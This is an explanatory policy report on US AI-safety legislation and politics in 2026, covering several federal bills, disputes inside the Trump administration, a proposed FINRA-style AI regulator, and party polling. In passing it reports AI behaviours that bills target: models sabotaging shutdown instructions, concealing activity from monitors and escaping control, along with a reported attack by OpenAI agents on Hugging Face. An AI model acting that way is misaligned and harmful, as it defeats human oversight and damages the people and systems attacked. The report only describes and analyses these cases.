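The clause is a worse trade for states than the sponsors' summary suggests. It protects all AI developers, while the federal duties apply only to those above 10²⁶ operations. A company that trained a dangerous model with less computing would be free of both federal and state rules in these areas, and the Commerce Department could not extend the duties to it, because the bill lets the department raise the thresholds but not lower them. The clause would also take effect immediately, while developers would have up to a year to publish their plans and arrange their first audits. California might therefore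 be unable to enforce its law for months before the federal one took its place. The words "new substantive obligations" may preserve existing state laws in the meantime, but the sponsors' stated aim suggests otherwise, and courts would have to decide.

On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders about any federal framework. They wanted Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and warned against eliminating "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet the second request, since the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for the safety plans, but each developer would choose its own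 risk thresholds.

The sponsors reply that one national standard is better than fifty. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin stressed that only a "handful of companies" would face the bill's duties. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, defended the bill more pragmatically, calling it "not perfect" but one that "can actually pass this Congress". Uniformity is a good reason to have one reporting form and one deadline, but it does not explain why states should be unable to regulate developers that the federal law would not cover. Subramanyam's argument depended on the bill having enough votes to pass, and by December there was no sign that it did.

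The Thune-Klobuchar draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan, but without a text it is unclear which ones. A duty of care could replace a few reporting rules or every state law on AI development. Maria Cantwell's objection to preemption under a weak standard would be much stronger in the second case.

### Objections to the other four bills

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gives the Energy Department a large new job but no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observed. The *Review* also called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The phrase is fair, because a developer that refused to hand over its model weights could not release its model. An underfunded programme might also test badly, or store some of the world's most valuable software less securely than its owners do. The sponsors can best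 answer with the bill's stated purpose, which is to give Congress the "empirical testing" it needs before it writes permanent rules. Hawley also argued that officials were already doing some of this informally, which would make the bill a smaller step. Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

The bill's definition of loss of control is also a problem, because it includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". That would cover a chatbot that gives a long answer when its operator asked for a short one. A definition this broad is tolerable in a research programme, but Congress would have to narrow it before basing penalties on it.

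The Kill Switch Act requires no testing before release, and the government could order a shutdown only after an incident. Its defenders can reply that three of the four kinds of incident (sabotaging a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitors, and loss of control) need not involve any damage, so the government could step in after a warning sign. A harder objection is that a shutdown order cannot stop people from running open-weight models, which anyone can download. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argued that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. Closed-weight models stay with their developers, so this answers part of the objection, but the bill leaves open-weight models to some other law.

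The duty of care in the Thune-Klobuchar draft is flexible, perhaps too flexible. A duty to take reasonable steps doesn't go out of date as quickly as a list of tests, which answers Speaker Johnson's worry about obsolete laws. But someone has to decide what is reasonable. If officials judged each developer by what its competitors do, the industry would in effect set its own standard, which the ARI-led coalition wanted to prevent. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that Cantwell also had concerns about how far the draft went. Thune had defended a "light touch" in general, but he and Klobuchar had not published anything detailed enough to answer these objections.

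Sanders and Casar's ban has the opposite problem of covering too much. Reason argued this in November 2026 in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, and the sponsors' own summary supports the argument. The best models of late 2026 already match or exceed most people at a broad range of intellectual tasks, which could be enough to qualify as superintelligence under the summary's first definition. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a much stricter definition, under which a system must work autonomously for long periods, match people in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Adopting that definition would make the ban easier to defend.

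The sponsors reply that the danger justifies a halt and that most of the halt is temporary. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The legislation would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced work until a regulator has set safety rules. The sponsors answer the objection that China would carry on by saying that the United States would pursue international agreements and use export controls. The pause has no fixed end. A president who opposed the new agency could prolong the pause by not appointing anyone to run the agency, though a president who opposed the pause would have strong reason to set the agency up quickly and write weak rules.

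### Where the bills stood in December

The Thune-Klobuchar talks gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill "as early as next week". By September 16, the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. No bill text had surfaced publicly by early December.

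The other bills had texts or summaries but were not advancing. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed Obernolte and Trahan's bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee due to consider parts of it. That bill and Lieu and Moran's, H.R. 9917, date from the same day in July. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been with Cruz's Commerce Committee since September 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Hawley's or Sanders's proposals in mid-September, while Kennedy was preparing to introduce another bill.

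Sanders and Casar had announced their ban on September 3 without a full text, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its level of support was unclear. They introduced it later that month. In November, according to Reason, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. All bills that had not passed would lapse when the current Congress ended on January 3, 2027, and sponsors who wanted to continue would have to reintroduce them.

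## Who inside the administration wanted oversight, and who opposed it?

Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured some government oversight of frontier models, according to several news organizations. David Sacks, who advised Trump from outside the government, argued against it, and by mid-September Trump had sided with him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Pentagon's Emil Michael reportedly leaned towards Sacks's view, but the evidence about them is thinner and partly contradictory. Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and the White House denied that its officials disagreed.

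| Person | Position and power over AI | Reported view up to the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff; coordinated the departments that dealt with AI | Open to some oversight |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary; a role in the June order's hacking tests, but no control of the government's model testing | Open to some oversight; helped design a new regulator |
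| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director; coordinates cybersecurity policy | Joined Wiles and Bessent in pressing for more oversight |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary; controls exports and the center that tests models | Wanted Washington to stay out of the way |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of OSTP, the White House science and technology office; advises but cannot regulate | Praised "flexible policy frameworks" |
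| David Sacks | Outside adviser; co-chairs the president's technology council; no formal power | Opposed a new regulator |
| Emil Michael | Senior Pentagon official | Wary of a slowdown and of rules that reduce competition |
| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary; controls military contracts | Fought Anthropic over military use of its AI |

### Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross

Wiles is a political strategist who did not usually handle AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) reported that she had been receptive to Bessent's worries about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to the financial sector. On April 17 she and Bessent met Amodei, although the administration was then fighting his company in court. A Trump adviser told Axios that the dispute had gone up to Wiles so she could "hear Dario out" and "start to plot a way forward".

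Her public statements reveal little about her view of testing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026), she wrote on X on May 6 that Trump and his administration "are not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity, which either a supporter or an opponent of testing could have written. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal carried in July, adds that she usually joins a policy debate only when it carries political risk for the president and needs a lot of coordination. She may therefore have cared less about the technology than about what an AI disaster would do to Trump, though either concern would have put her on Bessent's side.

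Bessent feared that hackers using AI could destabilize the banking system, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation published in mid-September. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that by May he was privately alarmed at how slowly AI policy was moving. He thought Cairncross in particular was too slow. According to Axios' June account, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

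Cairncross and Bessent had quarrelled over speed and territory. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, another summary of the Journal's investigation, reports that Cairncross has nevertheless since joined Bessent and Wiles in pushing Trump towards stronger oversight.

They wanted fairly modest oversight. In May, Nerozzi and Cai's *Internal factions in Trump administration clash over AI policy direction* placed Wiles and Bessent in a middle group that favoured a voluntary framework, with the government getting first access to new models. That is close to what Trump signed in June and much weaker than the compulsory testing in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The Daily Beast called the dispute a "bitter civil war", which exaggerates the distance between officials who wanted voluntary reviews and officials who wanted less.

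### Sacks and the case against new rules

Sacks left his post as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March and had no authority over any agency afterwards, but he could still reach the president by phone. According to the Journal, his last-minute call persuaded Trump to drop the May executive order. The call surprised and angered Wiles and Bessent, who later got Trump to sign the weaker June version. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) relays an earlier Politico account of the call, in which two senior White House officials said Sacks had passed on the industry's fear that the order would burden a young sector.

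Sacks's position, unlike Wiles's, is known from public statements rather than leaks. In late June, after the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model, he recalled that Trump had chosen a "pro-innovation" strategy a year earlier and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. Sacks called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. On September 1 he told G20 ministers that he opposed a new regulatory body because "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

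The Kimi argument is weak where it concerns government approval. The administration first forced a model off the market on June 12, about five weeks before Moonshot's announcement, and Moonshot had probably begun its work well before then. American restrictions could help Chinese developers in the long run, but these had hardly had time to have that effect. The "thicket" argument is better because fraud, hacking and product liability laws do cover AI, but those laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred.

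Sacks also had money at stake because, as The Daily Beast notes, he remained financially tied to a venture capital firm with large AI holdings. This is a reason to check his claims, but it does not refute them, and the companies asking for oversight had money at stake too. According to Axios, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on Sacks's work within the White House, including the push to preempt state AI laws.

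### Lutnick and Michael

Lutnick wanted Washington to stay out of the industry's way, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Atlantic. But he signed the June letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic, and Axios wrote that he had effectively created a licensing regime that could extend to other labs.

Lutnick also spoke like an official who expected companies to obey him. When the journalist Mike Allen asked on September 1 whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick replied, "We trust Anthropic." He added, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Curi (2026) reported the exchange in *Lutnick* and noted that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had repaired the relationship through several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross.

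Lutnick may have disliked permanent rules but been happy to bargain with each company as problems arose, which would explain these facts. Trump described a similar way of governing when he claimed that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. This approach suits a Commerce secretary because his department administers export controls, which give him leverage in the bargaining. Axios reported that Lutnick had been out of favour until the Anthropic dispute restored his standing. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official said of him in June. He therefore had something to lose from an independent regulator, though no official has said on the record that this was his reason.

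Reports on Emil Michael conflict. In May, Nerozzi and Cai counted him and Hegseth among the "AI hawks", who feared that China and other adversaries would exploit American AI and wanted strict controls. By October, Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, grouped him with Sacks as wary that a slowdown or new regulation would hurt competition among frontier companies.

He may have changed his mind, or one report may be wrong. But "controls" can also mean either limits on who can obtain AI models or safety rules for the companies that develop them. An official who worries mainly about China could want limits that keep American models from Chinese companies, but not safety rules that might slow American companies in building new ones. "Hawk" is ambiguous in the same way, since in this debate it might describe someone who is strict about foreign buyers and lenient about safety tests.

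### Hegseth's quarrel was about something else

Hegseth was the official most openly hostile to Anthropic, but their dispute, which led the Pentagon to blacklist the company, was over whether Anthropic could limit what the military did with its AI. People on either side of that dispute could support or oppose having the government test every frontier model.

Before the April meeting with Wiles and Bessent, both sides tried to keep Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon separate from its dealings with the rest of the government, Axios reported. An Axios source later contrasted Hegseth with Bessent, whom the source called "the more reasonable actor".

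The blacklisting also caused trouble within the military. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month it told them they could disregard the instruction for now (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*). Senior officials at the National Security Agency had argued that weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder to find and repair without Mythos. The agency kept using Anthropic's technology despite the ban.

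A federal judge struck down the blacklisting in late August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The company was still fighting another Pentagon designation, made under a different law, in a federal appeals court. These cases concern how far the government may punish a supplier for its terms of use, so they would not settle whether the government should require safety tests.

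### What the near-daily meetings discussed

Wiles, Bessent and other officials had met almost every day for months to discuss the risks of AI and possible safeguards, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. These meetings were going on when Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail but himself.

Officials became alarmed when Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, and they held urgent calls around the clock for days. One senior official called the model a "red flashing light". The regular meetings began after Sacks persuaded Trump to abandon the May order.

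Much of the work concerned deliberate attacks. White House teams, with Vance taking part, studied how foreign governments or other hostile actors might use AI to attack power grids and water systems, and the National Security Agency and the CIA sometimes contributed. They also discussed whether AI could help someone make biological weapons, and brought in staff from the Department of Health and Human Services.

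The July attack on Hugging Face intensified officials' fears about models operating outside human control, according to Raw Story's summary. Those fears are harder to reconcile with Trump's posts than the work on power grids is, because the officials were taking seriously at least a small version of what he had dismissed.

Over the summer, some officials who had championed unregulated AI growth privately came to see AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats as less far-fetched, according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times article of September 18. It also reports that insiders attributed Trump's public stance to concern about the markets and fear that a pause in AI's growth could bring down the wider economy. His post about the "Golden Goose" fits that explanation, but the insiders may have misjudged his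 motives.

The meetings produced little that the public could see. The clearest result of this group's efforts was the voluntary review framework. Sources told Curi in October that the Commerce Department had already used it to review top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That is an achievement, because those three companies make many of the most capable models. But the reviews were voluntary and did not cover agents that companies run internally.

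### The plan for an AI version of FINRA

The most ambitious idea from Bessent's side was a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel those who break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so this model differs from the self-regulation Speaker Johnson supported.

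In a July essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body of independent technical experts to review AI models. The industry would pay for its staff and computing power, and the government would oversee it. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

Bloomberg reported within days that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies, which were frustrated by what they saw as improvised government action. OpenAI had significantly changed a new model at the government's request, and both OpenAI and Anthropic thought the government's recent demands were excessive.

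A body like this could address Johnson's complaint about obsolete laws, because it could pay its experts industry salaries and change its tests every few months. Companies would also know in advance what they had to do.

The plan had a legal weakness, however. FINRA can punish brokers because Congress provided for such bodies in securities law. The administration was instead working on an executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cited two people who had seen a draft. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot create a general duty for private companies to join a regulator and pay its fees. Until Congress acted, the body would have depended on companies joining voluntarily or out of fear of export controls.

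The SEC was also an odd supervisor because it regulates securities markets, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public by July, though both were considering it. Even with listed companies, the SEC's main power is to require honest disclosure to investors. A developer could meet that requirement by truthfully telling investors that it had not tested a model for biological risks. Bloomberg noted that the SEC's role, the regulator's funding and the kinds of tests were all still unclear.

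The proposal's main opponents were company heads. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk spoke to Trump separately in the weeks before mid-September, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's summary of the Journal's article. They argued that the regulator would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also worried about who would run it, and said they preferred the administration's existing light-touch approach.

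This argument repeats Vance's Trojan horse suspicion but names who would benefit, and it has some merit. If a nine-member board chose the tests and five of its members came from the three leading labs, those five could adopt a test that a lab with a large safety staff passes in a week and a smaller rival passes in two months. The rival would lose about seven weeks on every release, and the board could defend the test as a safety measure.

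But a charter could give outsiders a majority on the board and require a federal agency to approve each rule. Someone who objected only to domination by the three labs should welcome these changes. Huang and Zuckerberg had broader objections, so a differently designed regulator would probably not have satisfied them. Huang said at a business event that safety is an engineering problem and that the industry can have both speed and safety. Zuckerberg said that each company could set a suitable pace without outside regulation.

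Musk's position is the hardest to follow. In July, Bloomberg listed him, Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised Hassabis's recommendations. But the Journal reported that he was lobbying against the regulator in the same weeks in which he endorsed Amodei's essay. He may have liked the idea until he considered who would be in charge. He feared that three labs would control the body, and his own AI company competes with them, so he had a commercial reason to object as well as a principled one.

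*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was still debating the plan as of September 2. That same week, American officials were urging other G20 countries not to create new regulators for AI. By September 17, the Journal was reporting that Trump had decided against the plan on the advice of Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk. At the end of the month, Semafor's *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* (Gold, 2026) still described the administration as rejecting sweeping AI rules.

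The companies could have created a standards body without Trump. CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) reported on September 14, in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed doing so. But Meta and others could have stayed out of a private body, a problem that a federal one was meant to solve.

### Commerce against OSTP

The Commerce Department and OSTP were also competing for influence over AI policy, according to Curi's September 2 report. Commerce had most of the actual power, including authority over the bureau that controls exports and the center that tests models. One source dismissed OSTP as a group of "thinkers".

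The rivalry showed at the G20 meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which the two offices co-hosted. Kratsios led the first day and interviewed Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg by video. Lutnick led the second, with Huang, Altman and Brown on stage. "I tried to bring deeply interesting people, but only in person," Lutnick said. A source told Curi that Musk would have travelled to the meeting if the offices had coordinated better, but another source said Musk's team had wanted video all along. Kratsios also raised data centres with Musk, although officials had reportedly planned to avoid the subject before the midterms.

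At the summit, both offices promoted America's light regulation as a model for other countries, so this is not a disagreement about safety. But the outcome could still affect safety, because the testing center's findings matter only if someone with power acts on them. Commerce can restrict a model's export after a bad result, while OSTP can only advise. The center's staff might also find it harder to publish a result that embarrassed the president if the White House took control. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, by then called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

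Accounts differ on whether anyone was coordinating these departments. The New York Times found that no single official was in charge of AI policy, according to Raw Story. Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, rarely took part, and the White House no longer had an adviser on cyber and emerging technology, as it did under Biden. But The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, written after Wiles had left, called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months. The two accounts could both be right if Wiles coordinated the departments without having AI as her formal job. She also had the rest of the government to run, which may explain why the departments had so much room to compete.

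### How far to trust these accounts

In September, Raw Story, The Daily Beast, 헤럴드경제 미주판 and Hindustan Times all published versions of the same Wall Street Journal article within about a day. Their agreement shows only what the Journal reported. Stronger evidence would be the same conclusion from news organizations with their own sources.

By that test, there is good evidence that Wiles and Bessent were open to some oversight. Politico reported this in May, Bloomberg in July, The Atlantic and the Journal in September, and Axios in October. Sacks's part in ending the May order is also well supported, by reports in Politico, the Journal and the Times. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune the day after Trump called off the signing, gave a similar account. Politico and Axios both reported the friction between Bessent and Cairncross.

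The evidence for the plan to create a regulator is stronger, because The Information's sources had read a draft of the order. Bloomberg and Axios separately reported that officials were considering the idea. The plan's outcome is less certain. The Information described the order as stalled, which means it could still be revived, while the Journal said that Trump had decided against the regulator.

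Other claims rest on one news organization each. Only the Journal reported that the meetings were almost daily, only The Atlantic described Lutnick as wanting Washington out of the way, and only Axios reported the rivalry between Commerce and OSTP in any detail. These claims may well be true, but unnamed officials in a power struggle have reasons to flatter their allies and belittle their rivals, and the remark about "thinkers" is the kind an ally of Commerce would make. Readers also cannot check whether separate outlets spoke to the same few people.

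The White House denied that its team was divided. In June, spokesperson Liz Huston said the president's team, "including Secretary Bessent and Sean Cairncross, is working closely together". In September, a spokesperson told Axios that its account of Commerce and OSTP was "fake news" and that the two offices were "jointly leading a productive and successful" summit. Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team." These general denials did not address particular facts such as Bessent's work on a regulator or Sacks's call. Anyone at the summit could also see some of what Axios described, including the separate days and guest lists.

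Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the AI task force that Trump set up after these events, partly acknowledged the disagreement on the record in October, telling Curi that "people have different views and that's totally fine". He also said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" about the need to win. Both statements fit the better-supported reports, in which officials shared Trump's aim of beating China but disagreed over how much testing that aim allowed.

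## Did the parties' voters and allies agree with their leaders?

Most Republican voters wanted more AI regulation than Trump did. In polls taken before his September 14 posts, most said the government had done too little, and just afterwards most said they put safety ahead of innovation. Some of Trump's best-known supporters also campaigned for compulsory testing. Democratic voters, like their leaders, leaned even further towards regulation, but only about half of them thought their own party would handle AI better. There is much less evidence that these opinions decided how people voted in November.

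### How each party's voters answered

Two polls conducted soon after Trump's posts reported results by party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, had more direct questions about the president. It deserves less weight because the published results omit the names of the pollster and sponsor.

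Three earlier polls provide further evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults, most of whom answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters in March. In May, Kahn reported a poll of Republican voters released by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger AI could pose to human survival. The institute presumably paid for the poll, though Kahn does not say so outright.

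| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 (Labow) | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | Prioritize safety over innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
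| Future of Life Institute, May (Kahn) | Government should be able to block models that threaten national security | Not asked | Not asked | 87% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 9–10 | Light regulation is a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead | 43% | 42% | 48% |

Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but majorities in both parties leaned the same way. In the Annenberg survey, 31 percent of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount, the answer closest to Trump's claim that it already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. Another 9 percent of Republicans said it had done too much.

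But Republicans had not turned against Trump over AI. Only 18 percent of them disapproved of his AI policy in the mid-September poll, while 42 percent were unsure. Seventy-seven percent approved of his performance as president, nearly twice as many as approved of his AI policy. They also thought, by 42 percent to 28 percent, that he put innovation ahead of safety, although they preferred to put safety first.

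The largest majorities came from a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, taken from September 24 to 27. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. A majority that large limits how much the two parties' supporters could have disagreed. If Republicans made up 30 percent of the sample and every opponent was a Republican, 30 percent of Republicans would have been opposed.

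The same poll's results are discouraging for supporters of self-regulation, since 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Vance shared that distrust but used it to argue for caution about regulation. He was closer to the public on the kind of danger to expect, as 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents. Still, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival, the fear that Trump had called a hoax.

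Quinnipiac also asked about the pace of development, and 47 percent of respondents wanted to slow it down, while another 30 percent wanted developers to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Jeffries's call for a slower pace was therefore close to the most popular answer, and a sizeable minority supported the pause that Sanders wanted.

Voters' views on state AI laws do not fully support either side of the Democrats' argument. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Only 16 percent of voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. But half of all voters wanted states to act only until Congress passed federal rules, and just 20 percent wanted states to keep their own rules indefinitely. The results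 show little support for preempting state laws without a federal standard. It is less clear whether voters would support Trahan's bill, which would replace some state rules with federal ones.

### How much depends on the question

Republican support for oversight ranges from 48 to 87 percent in the table, and differences in wording probably explain much of that range. The 87 percent comes from a question about models that threaten national security, so people could say yes without deciding whether such models exist, who would identify them or what the drawbacks of blocking them would be. Annenberg asked its question without assuming any danger, and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

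Napolitan's question mentioned that strict rules might let China take the lead. With that warning, support for regulation fell to 43 percent, still above the 33 percent who thought strict rules were the bigger risk. Republicans were slightly more worried about light regulation than Democrats were. The poll was taken in March, before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, and the balance may have shifted since. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that in Quinnipiac's September poll, 81 percent put safety before innovation and, in a separate question, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China. It noted that the answers do not show how people would rank the two.

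Support for regulation is middling when a poll question offers only the free market as the alternative. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* surveyed 1,074 likely voters in the week after Trump's posts. In that survey, 64 percent said the government needed to regulate AI and 26 percent preferred to leave it to the free market.

Support for international agreements also depends on how the question is worded. *Common Ground 2026*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026), reports large majorities in both parties for a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Its samples came from online panels rather than random selection, according to the program's *CG Questionnaire Iowa Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation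 or act independently, six in ten Republicans chose to act independently and six in ten Democrats chose to coordinate. A Republican can hold both views by favouring a treaty but not wanting American rules to wait for one.

### Why a large majority may not decide many votes

In a poll, people say what they think about AI, but in an election they weigh it against prices, health care and everything else. A small group that cares a great deal about guardrails can therefore outweigh a large group that does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of every 100 voters favour guardrails and 10 oppose them. If two of the 80 supporters and three of the 10 opponents would switch candidates over the issue, a candidate who backs guardrails gains two votes and loses three.

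Many voters had not connected AI with either party. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on September 29, asked registered voters which party would do better on seven issues. On AI, 42 percent chose the Democrats and 29 percent the Republicans, while 13 percent said there was no difference and 16 percent gave no opinion, the highest no-opinion share for any of the seven issues. On the economy, those last two groups totaled 10 percent.

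The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI depended on the question's format. When the AP-NORC poll let people answer that they trusted neither party, 39 percent did, and Democrats led by 23 percent to 21. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, AP reporters Ortutay and Sanders (2026) found that roughly three in ten Democrats and a similar share of Republicans trusted neither party. One person they interviewed, a Utah science teacher frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation, doubted that Democrats would do better and complained that everyone in Washington was "just sitting there".

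### The Trump supporters who wanted compulsory testing

In May, four months before Trump rejected guardrails, more than 60 of his allies signed a letter asking him for binding rules, organized by the conservative group Humans First. The signatories, who included his former adviser Steve Bannon, wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). They compared such systems to nuclear materials and aircraft, and wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves", almost exactly the opposite of what Speaker Johnson said in September.

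The letter asked for more than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would not make developers pass the tests. The letter had little visible effect. Three days after the *Examiner* reported it, Trump called off the signing of even a voluntary order. Kahn reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had phoned him. The June version of the order left out licensing, the letter's main request.

Bannon tried again on September 15 at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly, where Sanders also spoke. In March the institute had issued 33 principles for what it called a pro-human movement, including that people must stay in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Sanders said that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

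Sanders and Bannon agreed about the companies but not about China. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. Their voters divided along similar lines in the Fox News poll. An alliance like theirs could support compulsory testing, which requires no agreement with Beijing, but would probably split over a pause that depended on one.

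The two men's joint appearance is weak evidence of a mass movement, because the advocacy group that brought them together also released the 87 percent poll. Votes by Republican state legislators are better evidence, because those legislators had something to lose by defying Trump's order against state AI laws. Levy (2026) reports in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that by June 2026, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed laws on how chatbots interact with people, especially children. In Illinois, a bill that would require frontier developers to hire independent auditors passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

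But Democrats control the Illinois legislature, so Republicans there could not have stopped the bill. In Republican-controlled Utah, a similar bill stalled after the White House told lawmakers in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed". Florida's Republican House refused to take up Governor Ron DeSantis's proposals on chatbots, and its speaker said Trump wanted the federal government to be in charge. Republican legislators were freer to follow their voters on chatbots and children than on frontier models, where the White House objected.

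### The money on the other side

At the assembly, Sanders told AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates "who are fighting for serious guardrails on AI". Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, one of the largest focused on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, The Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network said it wanted one national policy instead of a patchwork of state laws, so it did not oppose every rule, but it set out to defeat candidates whose rules it thought would hold the industry back.

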